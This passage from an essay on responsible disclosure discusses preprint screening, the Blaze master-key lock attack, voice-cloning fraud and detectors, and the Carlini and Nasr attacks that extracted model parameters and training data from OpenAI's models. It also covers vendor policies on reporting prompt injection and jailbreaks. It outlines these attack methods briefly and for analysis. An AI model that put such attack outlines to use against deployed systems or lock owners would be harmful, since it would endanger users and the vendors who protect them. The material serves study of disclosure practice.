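It is hard to tell how well the screening works. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for terms from official lists of dangerous pathogens and techniques. The search picked out 2,361. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the titles and abstracts of the most recent 1,000 from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work might let a pathogen infect new hosts. It scored each paper three times and flagged the 232 that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. If the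 rest of the 2,361 are similar, it would flag about 1% of all the preprints.

That is not a count of dangerous papers. The researchers did not have human experts check the results on a large scale, and a second model's average score on the same 1,000 papers was about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. A flag also doesn't mean that bioRxiv made a mistake, because a screener may have seen the risk and judged that the benefits were greater. One flagged paper studied how coronaviruses spill over from bats, which public health researchers have good reason to investigate.

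The method suggests why arXiv could not simply copy this kind of screening for machine learning. Biologists can start from government lists of pathogens and experiments, but machine learning has no comparably settled list. As a control, Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 random arXiv preprints, and the average score was almost zero. Because the criteria were written for biology, that average is very little evidence of how dangerous the papers are. A method for generating realistic speech, for example, would look harmless under any list of pathogens.

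The Cryptology ePrint Archive, where Schnorr posted his factoring paper, is closer to arXiv. Its editors check that a submission is relevant to cryptology and looks like serious research, but they do not referee it. A ban on harmful results would be awkward there because cryptographers decide which encryption methods to trust partly by publishing attacks on them. Users of a method often need a paper that shows it is weak.

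Screening by one server also does little if the author can post the paper on another. James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink of the University of Oxford proposed that when one server flags a paper as potentially dangerous, the others could agree not to post it until it has passed peer review, according to Laboratory Equipment's *Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science*. They thought this practical because there are only a few prominent servers, among them arXiv. The agreement would block the easiest way around bioRxiv's screening, but authors could still post papers on their own websites.

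### Checks that come with peer review

Computer scientists have mostly tried to deal with harm later, when a conference or journal reviews the paper. In March 2018, Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed in *It's Time to Do Something* that reviewers should require authors to discuss the likely negative effects of their work as well as the positive ones. A paper with worrying implications could still be accepted, but reviewers would object if authors left those implications out.

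NeurIPS adopted something similar in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, including ethical aspects and consequences for society. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist. In the 2025 version, authors state whether their paper discusses possible negative effects and whether it describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They may answer no and explain why. Reviewers can also refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers. Neither checklist question covers whether the authors have warned the developer of a system that their paper shows how to attack.

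Security conferences ask authors how they handle disclosure. In its 2025 call for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, expected authors who found a vulnerability to protect affected users where possible, which nearly always means telling the vendor. It considered 45 to 90 days' notice before publication appropriate, and longer only in exceptional cases. Authors did not have to notify anyone before submitting, but they had to explain in the submission what they had done or planned to do. The notice period could therefore run during peer review, which is confidential. USENIX Security, another leading conference, began requiring a discussion of research ethics in every paper for its 2025 meeting.

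A preprint weakens some of these checks more than others. If the paper is already on arXiv, a rejection on ethical grounds comes too late to keep the finding from anyone, although the authors may lose some prestige. A reviewer's request to remove the dangerous details also comes too late, because the first version stays online. A request to notify the vendor still helps somewhat, because the vendor can start work on a fix, but it no longer gives the vendor a head start over attackers. An impact statement loses the least, because it was never meant to delay publication and readers can use its warnings whenever it appears.

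However, researchers who expect a reviewer to ask when they told the vendor about an attack have a reason to do so before posting. A conference could strengthen that reason by refusing papers whose authors posted an attack before notifying the vendor. This would work best on researchers who need the publication, such as doctoral students, but it would not affect a company that publishes on its own website and does not care whether a conference accepts the paper.

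### How much the server is to blame

Premise 2 of Hagendorff's argument is that preprint servers let authors skip the delay that responsible disclosure requires. That is true, but authors could also skip the delay without preprint servers. A researcher can put a paper on a blog, code on GitHub or a trained model on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Even arXiv reminds people who cannot get an endorsement that they are free to post their articles on their own websites. The number theorist in Chiodo and Clifton's question could announce a fast factoring algorithm in an email.

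In machine learning, code and trained models may be more dangerous than the paper, because a reader who wants to misuse a method will often find them more useful than a description. The sites that host them sometimes intervene, though usually after the material is public. In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's working exploit for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server while attackers were widely using those flaws. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then changed its rules to explicitly allow such material, but kept the right to restrict it when it supports ongoing attacks. In June 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board, after people had downloaded it more than a thousand times.

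Posting a finding on arXiv gives it more reach and permanence than posting it on a blog. ArXiv emails new papers to subscribers, and specialists check it every day, so a finding that might have gone unnoticed on a personal page reaches the people best able to use it, whatever their aims. If a colleague points out a danger, an author can delete a blog post within the hour, perhaps before anyone has copied it, but arXiv doesn't let authors delete a paper once it has been announced. These are reasons to be more careful with a preprint server than with a blog, but the pressures to publish quickly would remain even if arXiv closed.

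Authors who use a preprint server can still finish the paper, tell whoever needs to know, and wait until an embargo ends before submitting it to arXiv. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this in 2023, after they found a way to make ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data. They told OpenAI on August 30 and posted *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on November 28, 90 days later.

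Any delay has to come before submission, because bioRxiv and medRxiv will not hold a paper for release on a date its authors choose, and arXiv's moderation can make the exact day uncertain. Not having an exact date matters little if the vendor announces the flaw and the fix first and the paper follows a day or two later.

Authors who fear losing priority can partly protect themselves by publishing a cryptographic hash of the finished paper, a short string of characters that anyone can calculate from the full text but that does not reveal it. Once the paper is out, readers can repeat the calculation and confirm that the authors had written it before they published the hash. But a rival who posts the same finding during the embargo will probably still get much of the attention and the citations that come with it.

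Premise 2 is therefore better read as a claim about the habit of posting at once than about the servers. Posting at once defeats responsible disclosure when there is a vendor to warn.

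## What a patch does, and kinds of knowledge that have none

Hagendorff's third premise is that some machine learning knowledge has no patch. An ordinary patch works because a fix exists, it is easy to distribute, and its recipients want it because they are the ones at risk. A finding can lack a patch because any one of these conditions fails, and the right response depends on which one fails.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, separate whether an effective solution exists from how hard it is to spread. The five conditions for a worthwhile delay divide the problem further: someone can fix the flaw, a fix will exist in time, it spreads easily, users install it, and attackers are unlikely to find the flaw first. "No patch" can mean that nobody knows a fix, that someone has to deliver the fix to each user individually, that nobody is in a position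 to apply it, or that the weakness is a habit people have good reasons to keep.

### When nobody knows a fix

The clearest examples come from outside machine learning. Suppose a laboratory works out how to make a new virus for which there is no vaccine. Publishing the method might help an attacker, but defenders could do little with it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that HIV still had no vaccine when they wrote.

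This fails the second condition, but the failure need not be permanent. If researchers could develop a treatment within a reasonable time, a delay would give them a head start, and publication afterwards would do less damage. A 90-day embargo would probably be far too short, but the reasoning behind embargoes would still apply.

With nuclear weapons, it is hard to see what the delay would be for. Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether anyone should have published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. It would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities without making either better able to protect its own, since a blueprint for a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Some basic facts, such as the size of the explosions and the danger of fallout, would help people take shelter, but a government can publish those without the blueprint. An embargo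 with a fixed end would only have postponed the harm. (Shevlane and Dafoe note one complication, which is that nuclear weapons can also deter attacks.)

### A fix that someone has to fit to every door

In 2002, Matt Blaze, a security researcher at AT&T Labs, found a weakness in master-keyed locks. Offices and colleges use these locks so that a caretaker can open every door with one key, while each occupant's key opens only one door. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) warned that anyone with an occupant's key, access to the lock it opens, a metal file and fewer than ten blank keys could make the master key.

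The method works because an attacker can find the master key one cut at a time. Suppose a key has five cuts, each at one of seven depths. Guessing the whole master key could take up to 7⁵ = 16,807 tries. But someone who already has a working key can change a single cut and see whether the lock still opens. That takes at most six tries per cut, or 30 in total. Blaze's figure for real locks was typically fewer than 50. The method needed little skill, according to *Master Key Copying Revealed*, a New York Times report by Schwartz (2003). Marc Weber Tobias, who wrote a police guide to locks, gave the instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, who made a master key.

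A building's managers could fix the problem by giving up master keys and keeping the individual keys in a locked cabinet, or by buying one of the less common lock designs that resisted the attack. They could also limit the damage by giving each floor or department its own master key. But usually somebody had to change the locks one by one, and many owners did not want to pay. Lloyd Seliber, who taught master-keying for the lock maker Schlage, told Schwartz that builders often turned down even patented key blanks, which gave partial protection and added only 1 to 2% to the cost of each door. The third and fourth conditions therefore failed, much as they do when users have to move from one encryption method to another.

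The fifth condition had failed long before. Seliber said that the weakness had existed for 150 years and that he taught the technique to locksmiths. Schwartz reported that trade journals had also mentioned versions of it, usually as a way of replacing a lost master key. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote to a security mailing list that he and others had worked out a hotel's master key during a locksmiths' convention in Las Vegas. Several people told Blaze that they had done something similar in their college dormitories.

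Blaze first tried limited disclosure, circulating the details privately from autumn 2002 among people in the lock trade, law enforcement and computer security. By January 2003 a copy had leaked onto the internet, and AT&T decided that a public warning would do more good than harm. The details may not have been very private even at the start, because the Cryptology ePrint Archive's entry for Blaze (2002), *Cryptology and Physical Security*, shows that the server received the paper on October 23, 2002, though not when readers could first open it.

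*Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003) describes days of angry letters from locksmiths, most of which said both that everyone already knew the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. Blaze thought these complaints contradicted each other. They are more compatible than he allows if "everyone" meant locksmiths, since a trick familiar in the trade can still be dangerous once every tenant knows it. Sassaman (2003), writing on a cryptography mailing list, gave a better version of the trade's view. He wrote that people in physical security generally thought users were not the best judges of the threats they faced, and that it made little sense to push expensive locks on people who did not need them.

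Blaze had heard that the industry had known about the weakness for over half a century without warning its customers, who went on buying the weaker locks. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy made the same complaint about manufacturers in *Most Door Locks Insecure*. Another year of secrecy was unlikely to produce a repair when fifty years had not, but publication at least let owners decide whether to accept the risk.

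So in this case the missing patch was a reason to publish, while Hagendorff infers the opposite. It is less clear how well publication turned out. Tobias feared that criminals and terrorists would use the technique, and none of these accounts compares burglaries before and after publication.

### Nobody can update a released model

Training an AI model sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on a suitable computer. A company that offers a model only as an online service can quickly change it for every user. If the company releases the weights, it can later publish a safer version, but it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

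The first condition fails here because nobody can reach all the copies. The fourth fails because a misused model endangers people other than its user, who would have to replace the old copy but wants to keep it. A phone's owner, by contrast, installs a security patch because the flaw endangers the owner.

When Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, for example, it could do nothing about the copies people had already downloaded or any made from those.

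Developers have more control before a model's public release. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, to study the threat and help people defend against it. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the team at first gave the larger version's weights to researchers who asked by email, and made them public several months later. The team could turn down requests only until the public release.

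A developer can keep a model's weights private, but someone else may still produce similar ones. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, and two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. Still, many people who could misuse a finished model could not train one, so they depend on someone else releasing it.

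Since the copies are permanent, any repair has to be made outside them. For instance, an email provider can filter machine-written spam without changing the model that wrote it. A delay before release can be useful if the developer uses it to prepare such defences.

### A habit worth keeping

In March 2019, the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from someone he believed was his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and sent the money. The criminals called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the firm, then a third time to ask for another payment. By then the executive was suspicious, because the reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. This account comes from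 the firm's insurer, in The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The insurer's fraud expert believed the criminals had used commercial voice software, but investigators had not identified any suspects.

The weakness was that the executive treated a familiar voice as proof of identity. Shevlane and Dafoe use this case to argue that AI misuse is often harder to patch than software flaws, because AI can take the place of a person in ordinary social life. Recognising people by their voices is so widely useful that a society that stopped doing it would be safer from this fraud but worse off in most other ways. Methods that infer sexual orientation from photographs raise a similar difficulty, since people cannot reasonably stop showing their faces.

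Seven years later, the method is cheaper and the thefts are larger. Criminals can now clone a voice live during a call with cheap or free tools, according to ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do*. In February 2026, the chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of its parent company. A call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the request. The bank lost €95 million and later recovered about €53 million, Reuters reported in *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

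US prosecutors allege that another group used fake executives and fake lawyers to steal about $129 million from businesses between July 2024 and February 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, the group targeted thousands of companies and usually impersonated real lawyers at major firms.

These cases are still a small part of a larger problem. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received reports of $3 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about $30 million, or 1%, of that, according to PPC Land. The true share may be higher, because victims often cannot tell that AI was involved, as iTnews notes in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

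### Detectors

If people cannot stop trusting voices and pictures, software might warn them about fakes. Detectors do well in the laboratory. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) asked 1,768 people to classify short recordings as real or fake. The participants were right 68.7% of the time, and the researchers' own detector was right 94.5% of the time. Companies also sell detectors, but their claims are hard to compare. In *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), one vendor reports that its models led an independent test of commercial audio detectors. The test's organisers keep the correct answers private, which makes it harder for vendors to tune their products to the test.

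Detectors have done much worse on fakes that people encountered online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested openly available detectors on material that circulated in 2024. It measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so guessing scores 0.5. Average AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the academic collections where researchers had first tested these detectors, and many of the detectors were close to guessing. Commercial systems did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

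Some of that gap was easy to close. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) trained one of the simple image detectors that had done badly, using more carefully chosen settings. Its accuracy on the same test rose to 81%, just behind the best commercial image detector at 82%. But the fakes in the test were from 2024, and the generators have improved since.

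A newer test suggests that AI-generated and AI-edited images remain hard to detect. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 such images that had circulated online, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. One fake, submitted as proof that someone had cleared a fire hazard, was a photograph edited with AI to remove two parked vehicles. The ten specialised image detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine photographs. Each did worse than its average on earlier tests.

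General-purpose AI models did better. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged under 2% of the photographs. It ran with its reasoning set to low, so these results may understate what such models can do. It would help a newspaper's picture desk decide which pictures to investigate further, but a pass would not prove that a picture was genuine.

Detectors can also struggle on phone calls, because phone networks and messaging apps compress sound, which destroys some of the traces that detectors rely on. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) describes this as a recurring weakness of detectors trained on clean audio. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), heavy compression in common formats raised one detector's error rate on real-world recordings from 8% to 25%. Compression made no difference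 at four times the data rate, so a detector might work on a good connection and fail on a bad one. *RTCFake* (2026) trained detectors on speech sent through calling platforms, but still found a performance gap under extreme noise and on platforms that distort sound heavily.

A detector also has to warn people before they send money. *SENTRY* (2026), a proposal for catching cloned voices during calls, describes current defences as mostly analysis after the event. Running a detector on every call could be expensive and intrusive, as Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out in 2020, and would produce false alarms. Suppose a company receives 10,000 calls, one of which uses a cloned voice, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of real voices and 95% of cloned ones. It will probably catch the clone, but it will also flag about 500 genuine callers, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. Checking only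 the calls that ask for money would help a great deal.

Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When Grover's developers filtered its articles with a detector, those that got through were harder to detect until the developers retrained the detector on many of them. A software patch usually keeps working against the flaw it was written for, but a detector needs regular retraining, and its users may not notice when it is out of date.

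### Warnings and laws

A warning is useful if people can act on it. Building managers who read about Blaze's attack could change their locks or at least put the most valuable rooms on a separate system. People who are warned about fake voices can do much less, because most cannot tell them from real ones.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which listeners accepted a cloned voice as the real speaker's around 80% of the time. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found a lower rate, 59%, for clones of public figures. Even that rate is high enough for a criminal who can call many companies. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants who heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. They relied on hesitations and emotional expression, which current software can imitate.

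Warnings may also make people doubt real voices. Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar study from 2021. Listeners were about as good as before at spotting fakes (71.2%, down from 72.9%), but they correctly accepted only 64.1% of real recordings, down from 72.7%. The comparison does not show that warnings caused the change, because the participants were volunteers in an online game and the two studies used different recordings.

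Official warnings have not stopped the frauds either. In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, alerted banks and other financial institutions to deepfakes. Prosecutors say the $129 million scheme continued for another 15 months. There might have been more victims without the alert.

New laws are limited in a different way, because this kind of fraud was already illegal. Prosecutors charged the three men in the $129 million case with wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering. Police arrested them between June and September 2026, months after the alleged scheme ended, and extradition requests were still pending in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Fake CEOs and Lawyers Tricked Companies Worldwide Into Sending $129M*. The US Federal Trade Commission's Impersonation Rule of 2024 lets regulators heavily penalise people who use AI to pose as a business or a government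 agency, according to Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*. Heavier penalties may deter some criminals, but they do little about those the police never find.

Law enforcement can still reduce the damage. Fideuram got more than half its money back because it noticed the irregular transfers quickly and the authorities in China, Portugal and Italy cooperated. A law requiring banks to confirm large and unusual payments before sending them could probably do more, because it would spread a precaution that works however good the fake is.

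### Calling back

As a precaution, an employee who receives an urgent phone request for money can hang up and ring the supposed caller on a number the company already has. The employee then does not need to judge whether the voice is real. If the British executive had rung his boss in Germany before making the first payment, the fraud would probably have failed.

Similar checks have worked. When fraudsters imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, another executive ended the call by asking a question only Vigna could answer, according to CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18% Globally In 2025*. In October 2024, an employee at a New York investment bank authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million after calls from a fake chief executive and a fake lawyer, but the back office stopped it before the money left.

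The criminals have adapted to the habit of checking by using fake lawyers to provide what looked like independent confirmation. One defendant kept a handwritten script for these calls, with lines meant to stop employees from discussing them with colleagues, as Help Net Security reported in *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026). A callback is useful only if the employee finds the number independently, because a number supplied by the caller reaches the same gang.

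It also matters who makes the call. At Fideuram, the chairman believed the request and told his own finance department to make the transfers. If the finance staff had called him to check, he would truthfully have said that he gave the order. The chairman himself needed to call back, and staff may find it awkward to impose such a rule on the people at the top.

Of the substitutes considered here, calling back comes closest to a patch. A company can adopt it in a day, and it keeps working when the clones improve. But each organisation has to adopt it separately and stick to it even when someone is in a hurry. It also protects only payments, and cloned voices have other uses. A family that gets a call in the cloned voice of a crying relative has no back office to check it, and a voter who hears a fake recording of a politician has nobody to call to verify it.

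### The examples against the five conditions

The table compares these cases with the flaw in the Pixel 10 phone, which had an ordinary patch.

| Example | Can someone identifiable fix it? | Will a fix exist in time? | Does it spread cheaply? | Do people adopt it? | Are attackers unlikely to find it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 10 flaw | Yes, Google | Yes, in 71 days | Yes, as a download | Mostly, after a gap | Probably, but less so as AI improves |
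| Master-keyed locks | Partly: each building's owner | Yes, other locks and key systems | No, door by door | Often not, because of cost | No, locksmiths already knew |
| Cloned voice of an executive | Partly: each company, for its own payments | Partly: callbacks now, detectors unreliable | Within a company, yes; across society, no | Unevenly | No, the tools are on sale |
| Model weights after release | No, nobody controls the copies | Only outside the model | Depends on the outside defence | Misusers will not replace their copies | No, they can have the files already |
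| Virus with no vaccine | Perhaps, vaccine developers | Not yet, perhaps in years | Depends on the vaccine | Depends on the vaccine | Depends on the expertise needed |
| Uranium enrichment in the 1960s | No | No | No fix to spread | No fix to adopt | More likely, since few could do the work |

The lack of a patch is therefore a matter of degree. Hagendorff's conclusion depends on there being no useful precaution at all, and only the nuclear example comes close to that. Voice cloning, the best machine learning example here, has a good precaution for company payments but poor ones for most other uses.

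Whether a fix exists can also change over time. Researchers may find a vaccine, and owners eventually replace their locks. A detector that works this year may fail next year, while released weights can't be recalled. Someone deciding whether to publish has to ask what would change during a delay. If a defence is on the way and attackers are unlikely to find the weakness soon, there is a good case for waiting, even for years. If attackers already know and nobody is working on a fix, as with the locks, waiting mostly keeps potential victims uninformed.

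## Flaws in AI models that can be reported but only partly fixed

When a company runs an AI model as an online service, a researcher who finds a flaw can report it to the company, which can change the service for every user at once. The case for reporting it privately is then much the same as for a flaw in a phone or browser. But often the company can only make the flaw harder to exploit, because it does not know how to remove it.

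### Why the fix is incomplete

A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) gives an early account of how this affects disclosure.

Image classifiers, which are models that label pictures, are one example. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier give the wrong label. The winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness needed extra training on over a billion images. It still failed on altered pictures more than half the time, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 79% to 62%. A buyer who cared mostly about accuracy on unaltered pictures might sensibly have refused that fix.

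A fix can also create a new weakness. Lohn and Hoffman describe a possible defence that makes it harder to hide a tank from a model but easier to make tanks appear where there are none. Retraining can be expensive too. OpenAI found a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 and decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

Hagendorff concluded from the lack of patches that researchers should withhold some findings. Lohn and Hoffman concluded almost the opposite, reasoning that if vendors cannot secure their models, users have to decide what risks to accept and need to know about the flaws to do that. The British government does not disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one of many flaws brings no benefit. Lohn and Hoffman warned that applying the same reasoning to machine learning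 could leave the users of many systems unaware of the risks.

They also recommended publishing working attacks more often, which they thought fairly safe because attacks on machine learning were unreliable outside the laboratory. That advice is harder to defend now, because researchers had cheap attacks working on ChatGPT by the end of 2023.

The forecast that responsibility would shift from vendors to users has come only partly true. Someone who downloads a model must protect it themselves. But people who use a model through a company's website cannot retrain it or add a filter, so they still depend on the company.

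### Two reports to OpenAI

Two attacks on OpenAI's models show that how completely a flaw can be fixed depends heavily on where it is. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of a commercial model through its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use it. They reconstructed the model's last layer, the final stage of its calculation, which also revealed the model's width, a clue to its overall size. Companies often keep such details secret. For two of OpenAI's smaller models, the attack cost under $20.

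The researchers had thought of the method in 2020 but did not realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial services, according to their web post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. They asked OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from its models, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. They agreed not to publish the width of the newer GPT-3.5 models.

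Google and OpenAI responded by restricting a combination of settings that the attack relied on, and the researchers published once both had done so. Services that had never offered one of the settings had never been vulnerable. The restriction made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. It was close to an ordinary patch because the companies could close most of the leak at the interface, so it took effect for everyone at once and nobody had to retrain a model. It also affected developers who had used the same settings for legitimate purposes.

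The other attack exposed a flaw inside the model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to repeat training data that included a real email address and phone number. They recovered several megabytes for about $200 and estimated that they could extract about a gigabyte by spending more. SecurityWeek reported that the attack stopped working after the researchers told OpenAI about it.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' account for general readers, distinguishes the exploit, one kind of prompt that a company can easily block, from the vulnerability, which is that the model had memorised some of its training data. Blocking the prompt leaves that data in the model, so the researchers did not regard it as a full repair.

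It is also hard to tell whether such a flaw is gone. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further to behave as a helpful assistant, and this hid the memorised text so well that the standard tests found almost none. Under the attack, the model produced training data about 150 times as often as in normal use. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a later, peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper. It reports two attacks that undo this further training, while the earlier abstract reported only one.

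Even so, the 90-day embargo was useful because it gave OpenAI time to block the known attack. The secret was probably fairly safe. As far as the researchers could tell, none of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users had noticed the problem, and the researchers had found it by accident while working on another paper.

A much longer embargo would have been harder to justify. Unless OpenAI was about to replace the model with one that memorised less, more secrecy would mainly have hidden the weakness from companies building products on similar models. For a flaw like this, it makes more sense to end the embargo when the vendor has done what it can do soon than to wait until the flaw is gone. The case for withholding the method longer would be stronger if, for example, a model had memorised patients' medical records, because the patients could do nothing to protect themselves.

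### What vendors agree to hear about

OpenAI worked with both teams, but many AI companies have no obvious way to receive a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists for nine product categories. They looked for policies on the companies' websites, in search results and on the platforms that host bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

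Of the companies studied, 96 (36%) had no apparent reporting channel, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that build generative models did better, since about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no apparent channel.

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles:

- "Proactive" companies (46) say which AI flaws or products their policies cover, or at least offer a separate address for AI problems.
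- "Silent" companies (115) accept reports of flaws but do not say whether that includes flaws in AI.
- "Restrictive" companies (103) refuse reports about AI or have no channel for any report.

The last label is a little misleading, because only seven of the 103 companies explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many of those may be young firms that have not yet set one up. Companies may also fix AI flaws that their policies do not mention, as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has done.

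Among the companies that do mention AI, whether they accept a flaw depends heavily on its type. The table shows how many times policies include or exclude some of the main types. The numbers are small, so the percentages Piao and colleagues calculate from them are rough.

| Type of flaw | What it means | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Someone reaches data they should not see | 9 | 0 |
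| Model extraction | Someone copies part of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | Text from an attacker changes what the model does | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | The model produces dangerous or offensive material | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | A user gets the model to ignore its safety rules | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | The model states something false | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security failures. They also accept reports of model extraction, probably because it threatens their intellectual property. They are much less willing to accept reports of bad behaviour that any model shows some of the time. Some say such behaviour is expected, or that they cannot reproduce it reliably. Google says fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible, and OpenAI said that problems of this kind are not separate flaws it can fix directly. Some companies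 therefore treat the lack of a patch as a reason not to accept a report.

A bug bounty can reasonably decline to pay for every jailbreak, because the company could end up paying for the same weakness thousands of times. But people should still have somewhere to report these problems, and Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least keep track of them. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents they linked to companies in the sample, but only 5% of the companies accept reports about these problems. The incidents come largely from news coverage, which probably exaggerates the share of problems that are easy to see.

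The study tracked policies only until August 2025, when OpenAI was one of eight companies that directed reports of AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty for serious risks of abuse or harm that do not count as security vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it covers, for example, prompt injection by third parties against AI agents. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* explains, so a researcher who picks the wrong programme does not have to start again.

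OpenAI's new bug bounty still excludes jailbreaks, though the company sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The company will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. The new programme is an improvement, but it still favours flaws that are closest to having a patch.

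### Telling a flaw from an ordinary mistake

Vendors have some reason to be wary of reports about a model's behaviour, because everyone expects models to make mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns very little from one missed email, but much more from a reliable way of getting any email past the filter.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a procedure for separating the two. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer would state both in a model card, a public document describing a model's purpose and limits. In one of their sample cards, the developer of a malware detector promises false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless files.

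Suppose a researcher tests that program on 1,000 harmless files and gets three false alarms. If the promise is true, we would expect one on average, but three or more would still happen by chance about 8% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the promise is false. Thirty false alarms in 10,000 files is the same rate, but the chance of getting at least that many if the promise is true is below one in a million. The files must also be a fair sample, because testing only difficult ones could make a good program look bad.

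A report under this scheme identifies the vendor, the system and the reporter. It describes the flaw, says whether it is a single error or a systematic one, and explains how it contradicts the model card. It also includes the inputs the reporter tried and the outputs the model gave. The vendor checks whether these examples support the claim, then whether the behaviour violates the card. If the vendor accepts the report, it keeps the examples and runs them again on later versions of the model, because a problem that disappears from one version can return in the next.

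If the vendor rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel. Cattell and colleagues say that in ordinary software disclosure, a researcher whose report is rejected can only go public and argue for recognition. The panel could also look at confidential data that the vendor would not show the researcher, which might settle the matter without a public dispute.

The organisers of a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024 tried out model cards, statistical reports and a panel of this kind. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says the contest showed that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. The contest is weaker evidence about vendors that would rather not receive reports of their flaws, since a vendor that takes part in a contest has already agreed to receive them.

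The scheme's obvious weakness is that the vendor writes the card. Its scope section mainly excludes known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within a year, so many flaws with only partial fixes would be out of scope. But the vendor would have to admit them publicly, for example by warning that an image model is easy to fool and unsuitable for sensitive work. That would give users much of the information Lohn and Hoffman wanted them to have. Cattell and colleagues also suggest a limit on how narrow a card can be. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, its card would have to cover that use, whatever the vendor originally intended.

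### One flaw in many models

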